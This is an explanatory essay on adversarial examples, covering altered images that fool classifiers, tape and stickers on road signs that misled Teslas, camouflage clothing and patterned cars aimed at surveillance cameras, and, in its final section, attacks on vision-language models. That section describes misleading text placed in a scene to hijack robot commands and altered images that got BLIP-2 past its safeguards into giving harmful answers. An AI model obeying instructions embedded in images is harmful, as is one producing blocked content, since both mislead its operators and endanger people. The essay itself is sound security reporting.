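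In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis show or describe a series of such failures, including the turtle labelled a rifle, the banana beside the toaster sticker, the altered stop sign and a school bus in an unusual position that a network took for a snowplow. The bus differs from the others because its position alone caused the mistake. In the turtle's caption, they attribute the mistake to "deep learning", although the researchers reported it for only one classifier, Inception v3. Another caption describes "a baseball with foam", but the object was a 3D-printed ball with a pattern of colours and no foam. Marcus and Davis argue that trustworthy AI needs common sense and deep understanding, not just statistics and more data.

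Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) deals with a related weakness, misplaced confidence. In 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, he and the interviewer discuss a remedy from the book, dropout uncertainty. The method switches off random parts of a network and runs the same picture through it several times. If the label keeps changing, the answer is unreliable, however high the confidence. Christian's example is the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle in 2018. Its software kept switching between "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

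No attacker had interfered with that scene, and a method that catches ordinary confusion may not catch a picture designed to cause a confident mistake. Goodfellow had hoped that something simple, perhaps Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights, would solve the problem. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, he reported that the best results had instead come from training networks directly for robustness.

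Chollet draws the same lesson as Mitchell, Marcus and Davis. He thinks people project understanding onto a network that captions pictures well, much as they see happiness in a smiley face drawn on a rock, and that adversarial examples reveal the mistake. The warning is useful, but an adversarial example proves only that a network's answer depends on patterns that people give little weight. Such patterns also shift people's answers slightly, and nobody concludes from this that those people don't know what a cat is. Mitchell was more careful in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She wrote that networks don't understand their data "in the human sense", and that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and more data could change this.

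Some predictions about what networks could never do have proved wrong. Chollet wrote in 2017 that no amount of data would enable a deep network to read a description of a product and write the software for it, but language models now do this routinely. A network's weakness under attack is therefore a poor guide to what other networks can learn.

### Illusions, blind spots and other comparisons

OpenAI's comparison of adversarial examples to "optical illusions for machines" is a good one in several ways. An illusion misleads the same viewer every time and usually misleads other viewers too, just as an adversarial example can fool several networks. Both also affect visual systems that work well most of the time. But familiar illusions seldom look like ordinary photographs, and they make people misjudge a length, a colour or a movement rather than mistake a bus for a bird. ScienceBlog's *Images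 that fool computer vision raise security concerns* stretches the comparison by saying that computers, "like humans", can be fooled by optical illusions. It was describing the fooling images, in which people saw only noise or geometric patterns.

Szegedy had thought of calling the weakness a "blind spot". The term correctly suggests that ordinary use may never reveal the problem, but it wrongly suggests that the network fails to register something, when it actually reacts too strongly to a perturbation. "Blind spot" better fits a finding by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen's team, described in Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, that completely different images can lead a network to the same answer. In that case, the network does ignore something that people notice. Adversarially trained networks seemed to have more of this problem, so making a network less sensitive to small changes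 may also make it ignore changes that matter.

"Hallucination" suits the fooling images, since the network reports an object that isn't there. It suits the panda less well, because the picture does contain an animal, and the network misidentifies its species. The word also suggests that the error starts inside the network, which leaves out the attacker. By 2018, writers were using it for several problems. Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018) quotes a Wired report that used it for adversarial attacks, then applies it to Google's translation program, which turned random vowels and keyboard banging into sentences. Today the word most often refers to false statements by language models, so using it for altered images can confuse readers.

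The word "hacking" puts the attacker back in the explanation, but it suggests that someone breaks into a computer through a programming mistake. Marcus Comiter rejects both ideas in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Belfer Center report for policymakers, because the attacker only supplies an input and the weakness comes from the way networks learn. *Hacking AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, keeps the word but explains that developers often can't patch such weaknesses as they would a fault in ordinary software.

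Carlini adds another difference in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. People have to search an ordinary program for flaws one by one, but they can find a network's flaws automatically with the same method that trains it. His example is a cat that a network labels "guacamole". He says this is no real threat, since nobody would use it to attack anyone, but that it reveals a general weakness. Comiter is less restrained about the danger. He writes in his Belfer Center report that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light, though the best-known sticker experiment did not involve a self-driving car.

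The comparison with camouflage implies that the same things fool people and machines. Bruce Draper, who managed a US military research programme on these attacks, told Communications of the ACM that it is no surprise that artificial systems can be fooled too, but "what fools them is different". In his Belfer Center report, Comiter compares the attacks to the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up before D-Day to mislead German reconnaissance. These were decoys, meant to attract attention, so they resemble the toaster patch more than the panda. They also worked because they looked like tanks, and Comiter acknowledges that an attack on a network doesn't need this kind of resemblance. Hava Siegelmann, who started the programme that Draper later managed, gives a better military example. She describes a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows, which a vision system labelled a herd of cows.

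### Goodfellow's eight myths

In his KDnuggets article, Goodfellow listed eight misconceptions and corrected each one. One was that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods. His group had fooled every model they tested, including nearest neighbour, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training picture. Later attacks on support vector machines and decision trees support his claim. But Siegelmann argued years later that the weakness is intrinsic to deep networks, and said she would have no qualms about giving them up where security matters. The evidence suggests that switching to another method would not be enough.

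He was also right that an attacker doesn't need access to the model. Within two years, researchers had fooled networks hosted by MetaMind and Clarifai without access to their internals. Biggio argues in Communications of the ACM that this works because different classifiers often learn the same correlations from their data. The main limitation is that attacks designed to produce a specific wrong label transfer to other models much less often than attacks designed to produce any wrong label.

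Another misconception was that standard regularization could easily solve the problem. Goodfellow's group had tried weight decay, adding noise, averaging several models and averaging several views of an image, all without success. By 2018 he had added that dropout gives no apparent protection, and that weight decay helps only when it is strong enough to make the model rather inaccurate, as in Karpathy's experiment. He knew of a few indirect methods that helped somewhat, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label.

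Some people thought the best a system could do was detect adversarial examples and refuse to classify them. Goodfellow replied that refusing is better than making a mistake, but that a spammer would still benefit from messages the filter couldn't classify. His point still holds, and even refusing has proved difficult. Papernot and McDaniel developed a method that checks, layer by layer, whether a network's response to an image is consistent with a single label. It produces a credibility score, and the network can decline to answer when the score is low. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped develop attacks on the method, told Communications of the ACM that it also gives low scores to some pictures that the network labels correctly. Refusing can also be worse than making a mistake. A reader of Language Log who worked on Siri explained that an occasional strange reply to background noise was better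 than ignoring a real request.

Two of the corrections were only partly right. Goodfellow argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, rather than too nonlinear. As evidence, he showed that a network's raw scores changed in nearly straight lines as he added more of a perturbation to a picture of a car. This explains why networks can be extremely confident about inputs far from ordinary pictures, but researchers later found that linearity alone doesn't produce adversarial examples, and that the features a network learns and how it stores them also matter.

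He also denied that adversarial examples are hard to find and lie in small pockets, noting that one network had confidently labelled about 70 percent of random noise images as horses. Those images are very different from photographs, so they are weak evidence about what surrounds a photograph. His group found better evidence in the long stretches of wrong labels along an attack's direction, and Karpathy likewise preferred the term "fooling subspaces". However, small random changes to a photograph rarely fool a network, so adversarial examples are hard to find by chance, even though they are easy to find with a gradient.

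The correction that needed the most revision was Goodfellow's response to the claim that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice. He agreed that they are very unlikely to arise naturally, but pointed out that spammers create them on purpose. That part of his response is still correct, but he also argued that training on adversarial examples makes a network more accurate on ordinary images, as it had on handwritten digits. Popular Science repeated this argument and added that the training had made attacks more than 90 percent less effective. The error rates in the 2014 paper give a reduction of 80 percent. The magazine also wrote that the researchers had told the network which images were fake, but they had actually given the altered digits their correct labels.

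In 2018 Goodfellow reported that the strongest defences tend to lower accuracy on ordinary images, and showed how to decide whether one is worth using. Suppose a share p of the images come from an attacker and all mistakes are equally costly. A network that labels a share c of ordinary images and a share r of attacked images correctly then has an overall accuracy of

(1 − p)c + pr.

If a defence lowers c by a and raises r by b, it improves the total only when p is greater than a/(a + b). For one defence tested on ImageNet, Goodfellow put this threshold at about 7.1 percent. Another defence was not the best choice at any value of p. He warned that a stronger attack could change these results. If it further reduced the defended network's accuracy, the threshold would rise.

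In Communications of the ACM, Ilyas says adversarial training lowers accuracy because it forces a network to ignore fragile patterns that help it label ordinary images. He adds that the lower accuracy may be a more realistic estimate of how well a network performs if people expect it to recognise images as they do.

The last misconception on Goodfellow's list was that nobody knows whether the human brain makes similar mistakes. He was confident that people are unaffected, but in 2018 he co-authored the first experiment to find a small effect on them. He had relied on the same belief in his reply about refusing to classify, where he argued that it must be possible to classify adversarial examples correctly because people are not confused by them. That argument still largely holds, because people usually give the right answer when they can look for as long as they like.

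## Have altered images been used outside research, and do current systems still fall for them?

Altered road signs and stickers have misled cars on the market, and artists and privacy campaigners make clothes that hide the wearer from some detection software. Most of the known cases outside academic research are security demonstrations, art or protest. The clearest malicious use is still by spammers, who covered their images with noise in 2005 to get past filters. Altered images still mislead some current systems, but most published attacks on road signs failed when researchers tried them on four recent cars.

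### Wipers and stickers on the road

Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, looked for images that would start a Tesla's wipers in dry weather or make the car misread its lane. The car was a Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1 and version 2.5 of the hardware for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system (*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, 2019).

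The wipers used a camera instead of an ordinary rain sensor. A neural network scored the camera's picture of the windscreen from 0 to 1 for how likely the glass was to be wet. The researchers had broken into the car's computer, so they could replace the picture with their own and read the score. But they couldn't see enough of the network to compute a gradient, and each trial took at least a second, which ruled out attacks that need huge numbers of trials.

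They used particle swarm optimization, a search method that needs only the scores. It starts with 50 random patterns of noise. At each step, every pattern moves toward a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version among all 50. One search raised a picture's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The altered picture started the wipers, though it looked almost the same as the original.

An attacker outside the car can't change the camera's pixels, so the researchers put a television in front of the windscreen and searched for a pattern to show on it. Scattered black and white dots hardly raised the score, perhaps because the camera's resolution was too low. Worley noise, which graphics programs use to imitate textures such as stone and water, worked as well as sprinkling water on the glass. This texture can resemble water, so the mistake is less strange than the one caused by the nearly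 invisible change. Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply with its summary. Tesla said that drivers would not encounter a television in that position.

The researchers also made a lane line disappear from the car's display by placing patches around it, but even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers concluded that the lane recognition was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or covered lines.

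Adding a false line was easier. The researchers put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, treated them as part of a lane line and moved into the oncoming lane. The attack didn't require breaking into the car, and the stickers only had to look like road markings. The researchers gave no success rate. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

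### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had the first generation of Autopilot hardware, which used Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. McAfee's researchers had designed stickers to fool their own sign classifier. When they put similar stickers on a 35-mile-an-hour sign, the camera system read it as 85.

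They then reduced the number of stickers to see how many the attack needed. A single two-inch strip of black electrical tape was enough, placed so that it lengthened the middle stroke of the 3. Anyone could repeat this without a model or a calculation. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. In MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), a Mobileye spokesperson suggested that a person would also read it as 85. Both claims could be true, because someone who doesn't notice the tape may still misread the number.

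The car's cruise control could take its speed from the sign, and the car began to accelerate toward 85. McAfee's driver braked well before it reached that speed, but MIT Technology Review wrote that both cars sped up by 50 miles an hour, which readers could easily take to mean from 35 to 85. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, writes that the car was rolling slowly when the driver switched on the cruise control and that the test stopped at 50. He adds that the system also responds to the car in front, so the tape could not make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic.

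Tesla used this camera system from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 vulnerable Teslas were on the road. The same Mobileye chip may have been in as many as 5.7 million vehicles of various makes, but Stumpf knew of no similar test on the others. The tape didn't fool a newer Mobileye system in a 2020 car, although McAfee's testing of it was very limited. McAfee called its work "highly academic", and Fortune (2020) reported that the company didn't consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists.

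### Published attacks on four recent cars

Each of these tests covered older cars from one manufacturer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. The four came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which results belonged to which car.

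The researchers chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the sticker attack by Eykholt's group. They prepared each attack against two research detectors, without knowing how the cars' software worked. They then drove toward the altered signs at 5 miles an hour on an empty rooftop car park, three times for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to know about it. The table also shows whether each car kept a sign in memory after it could no longer detect it.

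| Car | Sign | Successful attacks | Remembered signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between models in the original papers. One of the successes was the attack by Eykholt's group, which had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time in its original tests, so a commercial system can be easier to fool than a research model. But an attacker who had tested only Car 2's stop-sign detection would have badly misjudged how the other cars would respond.

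Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds overall with probability

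pⁿ.

With ten moments and p = 0.9, this is only about 35 percent. A false sign has the opposite advantage, because the car only has to detect it once. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

or about 65 percent with ten moments and p as low as 0.1. In reality, successive moments aren't independent, but the difference can still be large. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even with full knowledge of the detector.

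Lu's group argued in 2017 that seeing a sign from many views would protect a car, and memory strengthens that argument for hidden signs. But memory can't explain all the results, because Car 1 resisted every attack without it, and Car 2 missed the stop sign under two attacks despite having it. Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the cars, although their analysis implies that such attacks should be easier.

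### Stripes that change the distance

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras placed side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. For a point x in the left picture, the software compares it with points in the right picture and looks for the shift d that gives the smallest mismatch, C(x, d). *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause trouble. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

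C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for any whole number n. Several shifts fit almost equally well, and each corresponds to a different distance.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's software judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and they also tested a real vehicle at the university's facility. The announcement gives no success rates.

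Repeating a pattern doesn't always work. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports a more elaborate attack, in which a computed camouflage texture on an object's surface blended the object into the background and made a complete driving system miss obstacles.

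The Florida researchers point out that ordinary striped fences can cause the same error. A car may brake for such a fence even though it is not an adversarial example in Goodfellow's sense. They also changed the distance calculation to handle repeated patterns, instead of only training models on more examples of them.

### Clothes and a patterned Toyota

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) developed patches to fool programs that detect people. Designers have since put similar patterns on clothing. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made a shirt in response to a police trial of cameras that classify people's behaviour at Kottbusser Tor, a square in the city. MWN Lifestyle (2026) reported on the shirt on 1 September 2026.

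In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says he trained the pattern with free software from earlier research and tested it on YOLO, the family of detectors that Lu's and Eykholt's groups had attacked in 2017. In his demonstration, YOLO marks every passer-by as a person except the wearer. When the reporter for 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* held the shirt in front of himself, the box labelled "PERSON" disappeared, and it came back when he pulled the shirt away. Gizmodo repeated Weckert's result with a similar detector that runs in a web browser.

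These trials show that the shirt can work on such detectors, but nobody reported how often. A shirt held up flat is also an easier case than one that creases as its wearer walks. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* states without qualification that AI video systems can't detect the shirt. Weckert is more careful, writing that the results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, that he makes no claim about the Berlin police system, and that the shirt doesn't promise anonymity.

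The claim about the patterned Toyota more clearly went beyond the evidence. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, runs a project called noRecognition. His program creates a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object underneath. In August 2026 he presented the project at the Def Con security conference. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and driven it past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras record number plates across the United States.

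TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes the researcher, Swearingen, as saying, "We proved it was effective," but the video of the test had not yet come out. A week later, Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that Swearingen had demonstrated how patterns could prevent cameras from detecting vehicles.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported in September that the camera was more than 90 percent confident that the uncovered Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera doesn't save a photograph if its confidence is below 75 percent. With the pattern over the car's body, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to respond only when the team also covered the windows, which meant the driver could no longer see out of them.

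Carscoops doesn't mention a test with a plain wrap over the same windows, so the success may have come partly from hiding the windows, which help make a car recognizable, rather than from the pattern. Carscoops notes that the wrap would make the Yaris very easy for people to pick out.

Swearingen's other figures come from his own tests. He says he has run about 31 million and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. But he told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he was still looking for one pattern that works on many models, so the 11 successes may have needed different patterns. He also has a financial interest in the results, since he sells patterned clothing and had raised more than $40,000 on Kickstarter. He keeps his strongest patterns off the website so that camera operators can't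 train their software on them, which is sensible if the patterns work but also prevents other people from checking them.

A smaller and perhaps more practical device is a transparent number-plate sticker made by the musician Benn Jordan and described in Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025). People could still read the plate, but an automatic plate reader either returned the wrong characters or failed to find the plate, depending on the sticker's pattern.

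### Why attackers may not bother

Opponents of Flock have simpler methods than camouflage. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites an NPR review of local news that found vandalism of the cameras in at least 36 states. People had sawed them down, shot at them, driven into them and covered them in paint. In September, Cox's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026) reported that one group had extracted the software from a camera. If that software includes the detection models, people who design camouflage patterns could test their designs on the models directly.

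Gilmer and colleagues expected this behaviour in 2018, when they pointed out that an attacker can simply knock over a stop sign. They still wanted researchers to consider future threats, but they asked anyone who justifies a study by its security value to describe at least one convincing situation in which an attacker would have to follow the study's rules, preferably one based on a real system.

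Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues summed up a similar view in the title of a 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives some reasons for this for software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients and have no convenient way to send it test inputs. Its inputs also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The most practical attacks on such software are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

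Readers could easily infer too much from the title, however, because an attacker doesn't need gradients to make an adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues in response that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. The Tencent researchers used a search of this general kind on the Tesla. It may also be hard to tell afterwards how someone made a misleading file or picture. The lack of known gradient attacks is good evidence that they are uncommon, but weaker evidence that nobody has tried one.

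Another reply is that the danger grows as people stop checking what machines do. Tesla responded to the road stickers by saying that a driver could take over, but a driverless car has nobody to do that. Steve Povolny of McAfee told MIT Technology Review that he was studying such attacks early because machines would eventually take over tasks that people now do. Plate readers already work partly without human review. If Swearingen is right about the 75 percent threshold, a car that falls below it leaves no photograph for anyone to examine.

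A Mobileye spokesperson disagreed about the implications, saying that self-driving cars would use maps and other data as well as cameras. Edelstein had suggested the same in reporting on the stop-sign stickers. Such checks would be less useful for a system that has only a camera, or one whose other data is also wrong.

### Models that read both pictures and text

Vision-language models take both images and text, so an attacker can also fool them with writing. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, compares a picture with a list of possible descriptions and returns the best match. When researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. The note was in plain view, and making it required no knowledge of the model. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, and words in a picture are often a good clue to its caption.

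UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports that misleading text placed near a robot controlled by an AI model can change what the robot does. Alvaro Cardenas and his colleagues call this command hijacking. According to The Drive (2026), they tested it on emergency drone landings, aerial object tracking and self-driving, using simulations and a miniature car that ran a model called DriveLM. In one simulation, an attack that had failed succeeded after small changes to the text's wording and colour.

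The researchers don't fully understand why the attack works. Unlike the attack on the panda image, it succeeds only if the model reads the words in the scene correctly and then mistakes them for an instruction. Training a model to ignore tiny changes to pixels wouldn't obviously help, and a model that reads signs better might even be easier to redirect.

Small changes to pixels can affect these models too. In Florida International University's *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (2026), Hadi Amini describes pictures altered to make a model give answers its safeguards would normally block. In tests that included BLIP-2, a research model from 2023, the altered pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful answers. For example, an altered picture of a traffic light got BLIP-2 to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket.

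The university's account doesn't give the starting figure, so "nearly doubled" could mean a rise from 5 to 10 percent or from 40 to 80. Amini's warning mainly concerns the small models that businesses use for routine work, along with open or lightly protected systems. His results are evidence that these systems remain vulnerable, but they can't be used to estimate how often the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would fail.
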